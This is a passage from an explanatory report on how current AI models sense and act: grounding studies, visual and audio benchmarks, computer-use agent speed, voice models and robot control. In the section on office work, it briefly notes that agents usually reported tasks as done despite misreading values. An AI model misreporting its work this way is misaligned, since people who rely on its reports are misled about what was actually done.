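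Outside language models, researchers have built soft robots that sense their own internal condition, and simulated agents that learn to keep internal variables stable. Kadambi and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet done this in the biological sense for a large multimodal model. They propose a test in which a model has a simulated energy supply and temperature, and has to rest or look for food even when this conflicts with its task.

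### What language teaches about the senses

A model that cannot smell may still learn a good deal about smells from what people write about them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models learn this way, using about 4,442 words that people had rated on 18 scales in two existing surveys. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?"), and five covered movements of the feet, hands, mouth, torso and head. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images.

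People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether each of four models matched individual people as well as those people matched each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of the 20 on movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

Training on images seems to have helped where one would expect. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on scales closely related to sight, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The benefit also spread to touch, where people's ratings are related to their ratings for sight. For both senses, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's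 ratings agreed with each other.

But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of that training. All four models are also old by late 2026. The more basic limitation is that the study tests knowledge about the senses rather than the ability to sense. A model can learn from books that people experience flowers by smelling them and still be unable to tell whether the flowers on a table have started to rot.

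People born blind show a similar pattern. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which they largely agreed with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals but differed about colour. Language can supply much of what a missing sense would teach, but not all of it.

### When two inputs disagree

A model may receive a signal and still not use it. Xie and Alanwar mention a study that blurred the images in twelve sets of visual questions. A large share of the answers stayed the same even when the image was completely obscured, because the models could guess from the wording. High scores on such questions are therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

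Audio models show a similar weakness. In a test called VoxParadox, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult", or three people talking at once say that there is only one speaker. Twelve models answered questions about the voices in 2,000 such clips. They gave the answer that matched the sound in 6 to 31% of cases, and the answer that matched the words in 64%. This was partly because the networks that process the sound had learned to recognise words and discarded much of the information about pitch, volume and speaker. Some of that information reached the language model, which failed to use it.

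To find out what rule models follow, Xie and Alanwar borrowed a method from research on human perception. When sight and touch disagree about the size of an object, people settle on a compromise that leans towards whichever sense is more reliable at that moment. For two sources with ordinary random errors, the best possible weighting is

weight on image = R_image / (R_image + R_text)

where R, the reliability of a source, is 1 divided by the square of its typical error. If the typical error of the image is twice that of the text, the image is a quarter as reliable and should get a weight of one fifth.

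In their first experiment, a model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. It received a picture of the marker, sharp or blurred, and a sentence giving the position exactly or as a range. The picture and the sentence each had six levels of reliability. On some trials the researchers made the two disagree slightly, then used the model's answer to work out how much weight it had given to each.

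All six models tested gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted less than a perfect observer would. If a perfect observer's adjustment counts as 1, theirs ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. In 39 to 78% of their answers, the models copied the middle of the range given in the sentence. A model that gave the picture an average weight of 0.3 had therefore often ignored it on most trials and relied on it on the rest.

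A second experiment tested the models on pictures that contradicted general knowledge. The researchers changed the colours of objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" Using the word "banana" lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points. With clear pictures, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time, so they were using the image. As the researchers reduced the colour in the photographs, expectations about an object's usual colour had more influence in five of the six models.

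These were smaller, openly available models, and four of the six were built on language models from the Qwen family, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude. People also have trouble ignoring words. In the Stroop experiment, they took 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares, and 110 seconds to name the ink colours of printed words that named other colours.

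Xie and Alanwar ran a third experiment on robot policies in LIBERO, a simulated set of tasks with household objects. They kept the scene the same and swapped the instruction for that of another task that was possible in it. OpenVLA-OFT, an open vision-language-action model, gave strikingly different results in two groups of tasks:

| Kind of task | Carried out the new instruction | Carried out the scene's usual task |
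|---|---|---|
| One scene used for ten different goals | 97% | – |
| Each task has its own arrangement of objects | 0–1% | 97–100% |

In the second group, the arrangement of the objects had always identified the task during training, so the policy never needed the instruction. Replacing the instruction with gibberish left success at 97 to 100%. The robot's actions didn't depend on the words, so a score near 100% on these tasks is not evidence that it understood them.

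Another model, π0.5, was less extreme. On the second group of tasks, it followed the new instruction 28% of the time, did the usual task 30% of the time, and did neither 42% of the time. How completely a policy ignores a redundant input therefore depends on how its developers trained it.

The researchers then tried to create the opposite bias. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the image alone showed what to do. They expected the policy to rely on the square and neglect the instruction. Instead, it ignored the square and followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, almost the same as a policy that had never seen a square (93%). The policy could already identify each task from the instruction, so the square added no information. A robot could ignore an added sensor for the same reason, unless its training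 data includes situations in which only that sensor provides the necessary information.

### Moving dots and tangled ropes

Tests that people find easy give a more direct comparison with human sight. In a classic demonstration, an actor moves in the dark with lights on their joints, so viewers see only about a dozen moving dots. People immediately recognise somebody dancing or climbing, and even newborns respond to the pattern.

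Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues made 228 such clips from recordings of human movement, 158 showing one person and 70 showing two people interacting. They gave models eight consecutive frames from each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels, and three descriptions to choose from. Two human viewers scored 93% on the clips of one person. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 34 to 41%, compared with 33% for guessing.

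The low scores are hard to interpret because eight consecutive frames cover only about a quarter of a second at ordinary video speed, which may be too short for any viewer, human or model, to tell some actions apart. A simpler test used a single still image. Gemini 2.0 took the dots for a constellation. Later versions recognised the figure when it was upright, but turning it by 20 degrees still confused all three models that Kadambi and colleagues tried. The models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier.

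Results from 2026 give a more mixed picture. Rasheed and colleagues tested six leading models on 55 sets of visual tasks. These are some of the scores for GPT-6 Astra, with the human scores where the test designers had reported them:

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Judging spatial relations in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
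| Judging them in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Answering questions about video | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Recognising what an image shows | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Interpreting microscope images | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Models once read poorly but now read at the human level, and they also judge simple spatial relations at that level. They do worse when they have to measure something exactly. GPT-6 Astra's error in reconstructing the three-dimensional shape of a scene was 2.3 times that of a specialist program, and it was also less accurate than a specialist program at judging depth. These programs show that machine vision can do better, so the shortfall comes from how general-purpose models learn and process images.

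Some visual tasks that look trivial are still very hard for models. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked models to count separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph, to follow one rope through a tangle, and to find pieces of cloth that matched a template. Three people solved an average of 96.1% of the items. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

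The researchers designed these tasks so that no single description of the picture is enough to solve them. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 distances between pairs, too many to put into a sentence. People solve such tasks by looking repeatedly. They see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, which jumps to a new place about three times per second. A model usually receives the whole image once, as a fixed set of tokens, but it can use attention to consult those tokens again as it reasons. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the failures as a problem with the models' behaviour that the architecture may not make inevitable. The models often stopped counting partway, or guessed where the rope ended without following it. Giving them more time to reason barely helped.

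Tools helped more, and coding agents that could write their own programs to analyse the image solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the items. The programs tended to fail on realistic pictures, and the agents often didn't detect the failures. The test has only 85 items, five for each kind of task. It also did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came closer to human scores than other models on several kinds of visual reasoning.

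*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on questions that ordinary people answer easily, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people had to answer each of the 2,876 questions correctly before it was included. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models, but got only 65.6% even with three attempts at each question. On counting it got 27.5%, far below the 82.7 that Rasheed and colleagues report for the same model.

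Much of the difference comes from how the researchers selected their questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably, so their test concentrates on the remaining failures and its score doesn't estimate how often a model miscounts in daily use. The test does show that such failures are still easy to collect in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also tell customers that counts may be approximate and that rotated images can cause mistakes.

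Fast motion is the least settled case. On MotionBench, a 2025 test, models answered 55 to 58% of questions about movement correctly, and often did little better than chance when the movement was quick or slight. In Rasheed and colleagues' 2026 results, the six models scored between 53.0 and 75.6 on questions about video, while people scored 82.6. The best models are now fairly close to people, but these scores cover video in general and may hide trouble with fast motion. A model that receives one frame per second will also miss a blink or a dropped glass that falls between frames, however well it interprets the frames it gets.

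## How quickly and through what outputs do models act in software?

A model emits one token at a time, while an animal can use hundreds of muscles at once. How severely this limits the model depends mostly on what the receiving software does with the tokens and on what the model misses while writing them.

### What the tokens turn into

For a chat reply, the software turns the tokens back into text and displays it. Program code and tool requests are also text, but a computer reads them. For speech, a model can write words that a separate program reads aloud, or it can generate the sound itself. Some models also produce images themselves, while others write a description and pass it to an image generator.

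Mouse and keyboard actions are the most general output, because they let a model operate almost any program made for people. The model writes the action as text, such as an instruction to click at a certain point, and the harness carries it out. Engineers call this computer use.

### From screenshot to click

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed 56 configurations of computer-use agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real Linux desktop. At the start of each step, the harness takes a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 2,040 patches at OpenAI's patch size. The model receives the screenshot, the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. It may write some reasoning before it writes a short list of actions, such as clicking 640 pixels from the left edge and 400 from the top, and then typing "hello". The harness performs them in order, waits for the program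 to respond and takes the next screenshot.

A person moving a mouse towards a button corrects the movement on the way. A model outputs only the destination, so it can't detect a miss until the next screenshot. Models now aim much more accurately, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right spot on a crowded professional screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

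With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.9 steps, 19 mouse or keyboard actions, 1,579 tokens and 89.5 seconds per task. Each step took about 15 seconds, with the model and the agent software accounting for about 13 seconds and the desktop for just over 2. On average, the agent performed one action every 4.7 seconds.

Most of the delay on the desktop's side is a deliberate pause. In OSWorld's original software, about 2.5 seconds pass between a click and the next screenshot, and 2 of those seconds are a fixed wait. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns the screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds, but the agent became slower, taking 99 seconds per task. In one case, it opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It requested another, which came 5.8 seconds later. Because the agent is slow to decide on each action,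 a screenshot taken slightly too early can cause a much longer delay.

A small model trained to operate phones can choose an action in about 0.2 seconds, according to *GUI-JEPA* (2026), not counting the time to capture the screen and carry out the action. It chose correctly on 70.9% of steps. A still faster replacement was less accurate, at 61.0%.

### How well the agents do

These are some of the average scores and times that Aggarwal and colleagues measured on 50 OSWorld tasks, with the published human figures:

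| | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 87.6% | 86 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 90.8% | 90 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 91.6% | 127 s |
| People | 72.4% | 112 s |

The comparison is approximate because the human figures come from the original 369 tasks. The models' scores also include partial credit, but this makes little difference here because GPT-6 Astra completed 87.2% of the tasks in full. It mostly failed the same tasks each time. Over five attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it got full credit every time on 42 and never on six.

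Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the model works "often at superhuman speed". The OSWorld times fit that description, but only by a modest margin. *ComponentBench* (2026) found that older and smaller models were slower than people at using individual interface components. The fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as people, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 72 seconds on tasks that took people about three. Task length probably explains part of the difference. A model needs a screenshot and a round of computation even for a trivial adjustment, while on longer tasks people also have to stop, read and work out what to do.

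Longer tasks are still harder. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9% at its highest effort and took about 21 minutes per task. OpenAI reports 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes, based on simulated delays and a different selection of tasks. On the later version 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Partial credit matters much more on these long tasks, because an agent can do most of a long job without finishing it. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version, at 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, but at 41.7% when a task counts only if everything in it is right.

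Models can now do most ordinary office work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and two other models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading values on the screen, a problem of perception like those with tangled ropes and piles of eggs. The models usually reported the work as done despite these errors.

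### Output in bits per second

To compare a model's writing with the typist's 10 bits per second, we need a token speed and an amount of information per token. When Aggarwal and colleagues compare models at a common speed, they use 100 tokens per second. The typist's figure assumed one bit per character, and a token of English is about four characters long:

100 tokens/s × 4 characters/token × 1 bit/character = 400 bits/s

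By this measure, the model writes 40 times as fast as an expert typist and about 30 times as fast as a lecturer, whose speech carries 13 bits per second. The model is still ten times as fast as speech at the higher figure of 39 bits per second. The "fast" modes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell can roughly double a model's usual speed.

The assumption of one bit per character may be too high, because text from models could be more predictable than text from people. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) estimated 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word for about 100 million words of essays from 18 models, against 0.72 for written American English. The absolute values can't be right, since one bit per character is about 5 bits per word, and Scharringhausen acknowledges that his samples are too small for the method. If the ratio between model and human text is right, the model's 400 bits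 per second would fall to between 320 and 345. But all the model essays answered the same kind of request ("Write an essay about ..."), which would make human writing repetitive too.

The software usually picks each token partly at random, and Zheng and Meister's formula subtracts variation that the task doesn't explain. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this variation as a branching factor, the effective number of options for the next token. If that number were two, 1 of the 4 bits in each token would be random, which would leave 300 bits per second. The exact figure depends on the model and the prompt, but a few hundred bits per second is a reasonable estimate for writing.

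For computer use, the rate is much lower. GPT-6 Astra produced its 1,579 tokens in about 76 seconds of agent time, or 21 tokens per second, because much of that time goes on sending requests and processing screenshots. At 4 bits per token, this makes 84 bits per second. Even that includes reasoning, which changes nothing on the screen. Suppose we count only the 19 actions and treat each as a choice among 1,000 equally likely options, or 10 bits:

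19 actions × 10 bits ÷ 89.5 s ≈ 2 bits/s

This is only an illustration, since a single action can type a whole paragraph. People manage about 5 or 6 bits per second in tests where they only point with a mouse, and they would score far lower while working through a spreadsheet. So a model writes much faster than any person types, but it operates a screen at roughly a human pace.

### Programs and parallel copies

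A model can save time by planning several actions at once. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort, to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

A model can save more time by getting other software to do the repetition. In one OSWorld task, GPT-6 Astra had to tidy a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. On one attempt it entered separate formulas for successive rows, which took seven steps and 97 seconds. On another it selected all 28 cells, entered one formula for the whole column and saved the file, which took two steps and 40 seconds.

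A script of 50 tokens can rename 10,000 files in a few seconds without the model producing another token. The script contains about 200 bits, and the renaming adds nothing to the throughput because the script and the old name determine each new name. A skilled cube solver's finger movements add nothing for the same reason. A count of bits is therefore a poor measure of how much a model gets done.

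Artificial Analysis found that the top models also did better at office work with code tools than with a browser, scoring about 2 points higher at a half to a third of the cost. Code can read the number in a spreadsheet cell directly, so the model doesn't risk misreading it from a picture.

A program can also react to events. A few lines of code can check a sensor a thousand times per second and close a valve as soon as the pressure gets too high. This is closed-loop control with a delay of milliseconds, even if the model that wrote the code needs ten seconds to respond. It works somewhat like a person's intention to hold still, which sets up fast reflexes in advance. However, the program can handle only the situations its author planned for, and anything else has to wait for the model.

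Developers can also run many copies of a model. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, each working on part of a job. A thousand copies, each writing at 400 bits per second, would together produce 400,000. Meister imagined a brain with a thousand trains of thought, and software can now do something close to that.

The real total is lower, because copies of one model tend to write similar things when they get similar tasks. A person or model also has to read the results. If each of a thousand copies sent back a report of 500 tokens, the reports would fill half of a million-token context window. Extra copies also don't shorten the delay of a single step, so a thousand agents that each need 15 seconds to respond will all be too late for an event that lasts one second.

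### Taking turns

An ordinary chat model processes the user's message and then generates a reply. While it writes, the only new tokens it receives are its own, and Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* says that "its perception freezes". If the user spots a mistake halfway through and sends a correction, the software can either hold the correction until the reply is finished or stop the reply and start another.

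Computer-use agents have the same problem, since the screen can change while they decide what to do. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 6.5 seconds passes on OSWorld between a screenshot and the action based on it. A window that pops up during this gap may cover the button the agent is about to click.

Their remedy for stale screenshots, NightWatch, is a small model that watches the screen continuously. When something important changes, the harness can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel a click whose target has disappeared, or wake the agent as soon as a page has loaded. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, this raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%. On 100 OSWorld tasks, it cut time spent outside reasoning by a third, while the success rate stayed about the same. Stale screenshots clearly cause some failures, but most failures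 on the changing pages must have had other causes.

Waiting for turns is a bigger problem in spoken conversation, where people say "mm-hm" while somebody else is talking, interrupt, and pause mid-sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how earlier voice systems dealt with this. The first ChatGPT Voice used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. Its successor handled sound within a single model but still relied on silence to tell when the user had finished, so a pause for thought could trigger a reply too early.

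### Listening while speaking

Moshi, a full-duplex model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, could already listen while it spoke, but it was fairly small and handled only speech.

In May 2026, Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, presented TML-Interaction-Small, a larger model that also receives video. It processes 200 milliseconds of input, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats this until the session ends. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that the model still either reads or writes at any moment, but the slices are so short that it seems to do both at once. While the user talks, it mostly outputs silence, but it can do something else five times per second.

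Thinking Machines measured how long several models took to start speaking after the user had finished:

| Model | Response time |
|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | 1.63 s |
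| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 s |

On a separate test of interruptions, background speech and similar situations, the new model scored 77.8 and the best rival 54.3. These comparisons predate OpenAI's GPT-Live.

The company also tested whether models speak up when something visible changes. In one test, a voice asks the model to count someone's repetitions of an exercise, and a silent video of the exercise follows. In another, the model must say "start" when a person begins a certain action and "stop" when they finish. In a third, the model is asked a question that the video answers only later, and it should stay quiet until then. Thinking Machines reports that no existing model could meaningfully do any of these. The other models stayed silent or gave wrong answers because their software waited for a spoken cue.

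The company chose and adapted these tests itself, and they measure exactly what it designed its model to do. When it had to answer spoken questions about a video, the model scored 54.0%, below GPT-Realtime-2.0 (57.5%) and Qwen (59.0%). It is better at choosing when to speak than at understanding what it sees. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* suggests that processing images lightly to save time could also make the model miss fine details such as text.

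OpenAI brought full-duplex voice to ordinary ChatGPT users in July 2026 with GPT-Live. The model decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. In early trials at Speak, which makes a language tutor, the model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). At launch, GPT-Live could not receive video or a shared screen, so users who wanted either had to use an older voice mode.

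A continuous conversation eventually fills the context window, even when nobody says much. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how GPT-Live handles this. The system condenses the earlier conversation, which makes its key-value cache useless because the cache holds results for the old tokens. Rebuilding the cache takes time, so the system prepares a second copy of the model with the condensed version while the first copy keeps talking. Once the second copy has caught up, it takes over, and the user hears no break. From then on, the model has only the condensed version of what the user said earlier.

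### Watching while speaking

Conversation also depends on what people can see. *VideoFDB*, by Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, uses 237 clips from real video calls, covering 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour. In one example, a speaker stops mid-sentence, looks away and raises their head. Another person would wait, but a model that uses only the audio may start talking.

A language model judged the responses on a scale from 0 to 5. People scored 4.20, and the best of seven models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, scored 3.40. None of the models scored higher overall with video than with sound alone.

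Mazumdar and colleagues describe two ways the models failed. In "captioning collapse", the model describes the user instead of talking with them, with remarks such as "I can see you're ...". Mini-Omni2 did this in 87% of clips. In "visual-stream ignorance", the model gives nearly the same answers with and without the video, as GPT-Realtime-mini did.

The usual rate of one frame per second is part of the problem, because a glance or a raised hand may last only a second or two. But a higher rate alone doesn't solve it: MiniCPM-o 4.5 was the only model that let the researchers change the rate, and its fluency score fell from 3.55 to 2.33 when they raised the rate beyond two frames per second.

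Fast responses can be badly timed. In the VideoFDB clips, people responded after a median of 1.4 seconds and scored 90% for timing, while one model, VITA-1.5, responded after 0.4 seconds and scored 58%. When a conversation is full of pauses, good timing depends partly on knowing when to wait. VideoFDB didn't include GPT-Live or the Thinking Machines model, so we don't know how the newest full-duplex systems would do.

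### Why designers pair a fast model with a slow one

At 100 tokens per second, a model can write only 20 tokens in a 200-millisecond slice. The 1,579 tokens that GPT-6 Astra used for an average desktop task would take about 16 seconds. A single model that stopped to reason for that long would leave the user in silence and miss anything they said. Larger models also need more computation for each token, and Thinking Machines says that its larger models are still too slow for live conversation.

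So designers keep a fast model in the conversation and give the harder work to a slower one. GPT-Live first used GPT-5.5 as the slower model, and developers can now connect it to GPT-6 Astra. Thinking Machines also uses a background model, and *DuplexOmni* (2026), a research system, separates an "interaction layer" from a "thinking layer". Robot designers often make a similar split. NightWatch's small model, by contrast, only sends the harness information about what is happening on the screen and never chooses an action.

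The fast model has to detect when a question is too hard for it, and if it fails, the user gets a quick but poor answer. If it passes the question to the slow model, it has to keep the conversation going until the result arrives. OpenAI's engineers give the slow model the conversation so far as soon as a session starts, which saves time on the first request, but they write that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response".

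The two models also have to share context. Thinking Machines sends its background model the whole conversation, not just the question, but the user may change their mind while that model is working. The fast model then has to detect that the result is out of date, or fit it into a conversation that has changed. The fast model's own ability still matters because it also does most of the talking. On a test of following instructions in spoken conversation, TML-Interaction-Small scored 43.4%, ahead of GPT-Realtime-2.0 with minimal reasoning (37.6%). With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-Realtime-2.0 scored 48.5% but took four times as long to start speaking.

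## Can current models control robot bodies?

A robot that is losing its balance keeps falling while a model decides what to do, whereas a spreadsheet stays as it is until the model acts. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected twelve language models, about half of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, to several robot bodies. Most of the bodies were simulated: a four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom, a humanoid with 29, and an arm with 7. They also let models steer a real four-legged robot around an office.

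### From motor torques to steering commands

The models controlled these bodies in four ways:

| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every movement, in some tests down to the torque (turning force) at each joint |
| Programming | Writes a Python program that reads the sensors and sets the motors |
| Training | Designs the reward and training schedule for a new network, which then moves the robot |
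| Supervision | Gives commands to a network that somebody has already trained to move the robot |

When models controlled the legged robots directly, the researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out each action. Controlling the legs in real time takes about 83 commands per second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 per second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

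Even when given all the time they needed, the models mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't get it to stand up from a collapsed position, and no model got the humanoid to stand up. An error at one joint changes the load on the others, so a model has to get a dozen or more numbers right at the same time, many times in a row.

Programming worked better because a finished program runs without waiting for the model. Several Claude models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, long enough to show that it was stable. But few managed this on their first attempt.

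The arm is fixed to its base and can't fall over, so the researchers left this simulation running while the models were thinking. The models received camera images and force readings, and replied with gripper movements. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of 40 household tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Newer models got further before they failed, but a single bad grasp could still ruin an attempt.

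Language models did much better when they supervised another trained model. When a trained network handled the legs and the language model set only the speed and direction, the best model scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. For the arm, a vision-language-action model (VLA) called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Having language models supervise MolmoAct raised success far above direct control, but on the 40 standard tasks every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, did worse as a supervisor than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, several language models improved on it, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. With only 36 trials per model, the ranking is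 uncertain, but the overall pattern makes sense because a supervisor can help only where the policy makes mistakes that the supervisor can correct.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, give typical speeds for each stage of the process:

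1. The network receives the latest camera images, the instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints.
2. In 50 to 300 milliseconds, it predicts a "chunk", a sequence of target positions for the next half-second to two seconds.
3. Software passes these targets on one by one, 10 to 50 times per second. Simpler control loops, called servos, compare each joint's actual position with its target and adjust the motor up to 1,000 times per second.
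4. After a set number of targets, the network receives new images and predicts the next chunk.

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) output target positions as tokens, one after another, as a language model outputs words. Others, such as π0, start with random numbers for a whole chunk of targets and refine them together in several steps, so they don't produce their output one token at a time. For two arms with seven controls each, a chunk of 50 targets contains 700 numbers, but it carries much less information than 700 unrelated numbers would, because each target is nearly the same as the one before.

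Chunks let a slow network produce smooth movement, but the network doesn't react to anything that happens while a chunk is running. If somebody bumps the arm, only the servos respond, and they push back towards the planned position whether or not that is sensible. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT as having two clocks. At 20 movements per second, the arm corrects its position every 50 milliseconds, but the network processes a new view of the scene only once every 400 milliseconds.

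Looking more often can greatly improve a model's performance. In the same tests, at 100 movements per second, π0.5 scored 0.93 out of 1 when it could replan frequently, but 0.49 when it had to finish each chunk before replanning.

Shorter chunks can help, but the robot may then finish one before the next is ready. *When to Switch* (2026) tested a real robot with chunks of five movements. The robot spent 2.1 seconds of an average 12.6-second task without a new command, even though the software began computing each chunk while the robot was still carrying out the previous one. Each new chunk is also based on images that are out of date by the time it starts. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a small network that forecasts the state of the robot and scene when the chunk will start, so that the VLA can plan for that state.

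### Pairing a slow planner with a fast controller

Robot designers, like the makers of voice assistants, often pair a large, slow model with a smaller, faster one. In Helix, which the company Figure AI presented in 2025, a slow vision-language model sends a smaller network a list of numbers summarising the scene and the goal. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller network updates the robot's movements 200 times per second.

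*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared several ways of dividing the work between GPT-6 Astra and π0.5. The tests came from RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for robot arms:

| Arrangement | Success |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% |
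| GPT-6 Astra reviews them two at a time and has notes from demonstrations | 54.2% |

The planner helped only when it checked the controller's proposals. But checking takes time, and the best arrangement used nearly seven times as many tokens as the next best.

Supervision improved π0.5 here, whereas in July it had made MolmoAct worse. Part of the reason is probably that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than the older Claude models used in July. But π0.5 also had far more room to improve, because it fails at most RoboDojo tasks, while MolmoAct was already good at the standard household tasks.

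### What leading robot systems can sense and do

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with the 40 robot policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard on 10 September 2026. These are the success rates of GPT-6 Astra and the three best policies, in per cent:

| | Average | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
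| DM0.5 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) | 14.9 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.9 | 18.8 | 23.7 | 6.6 | 3.6 |

Even the best systems failed at more than three-quarters of the tasks on average, but they failed at different ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 40% of the episodes in which the robot had to arrange the answer to an equation, while no public policy solved any. GPT-6 Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. Its small lead in the average means little, because only GPT-6 Astra had written descriptions of the tasks and how they were scored.

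According to Zhang and Deng, most robot policies control movement 5 to 50 times per second and rely mainly on cameras. This leaves them without touch, the sense that matters most once a hand has closed around an object. A person's grip tightens about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip. A network that receives new images every 400 milliseconds will often miss the start of the slip, and cameras may not capture it at all.

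Robots can have touch sensors, but no type does everything human skin does. Pads with a tiny camera inside can detect finer detail than skin, but they send only 30 to 60 images per second. Films that produce a voltage when they bend can detect vibrations thousands of times per second, but not steady pressure. Soft sensors also wear out quickly, and most robot hands have them only on the fingertips.

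Even with better sensors, the policy would still need to respond in time. It updates 10 to 60 times per second, which is too slow to catch the rapid vibrations that signal a slip. OmniTacTune avoids part of this problem by leaving the main policy unchanged and adding a small network that uses touch to correct the policy's targets while a chunk of actions is running. Zhang and Deng report that this raised success on contact-heavy tasks from 5–40% to 85–100%, after 40 to 80 minutes of training on the real robot. Missing touch was therefore a large part of the problem on these tasks.

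### General-purpose models since July

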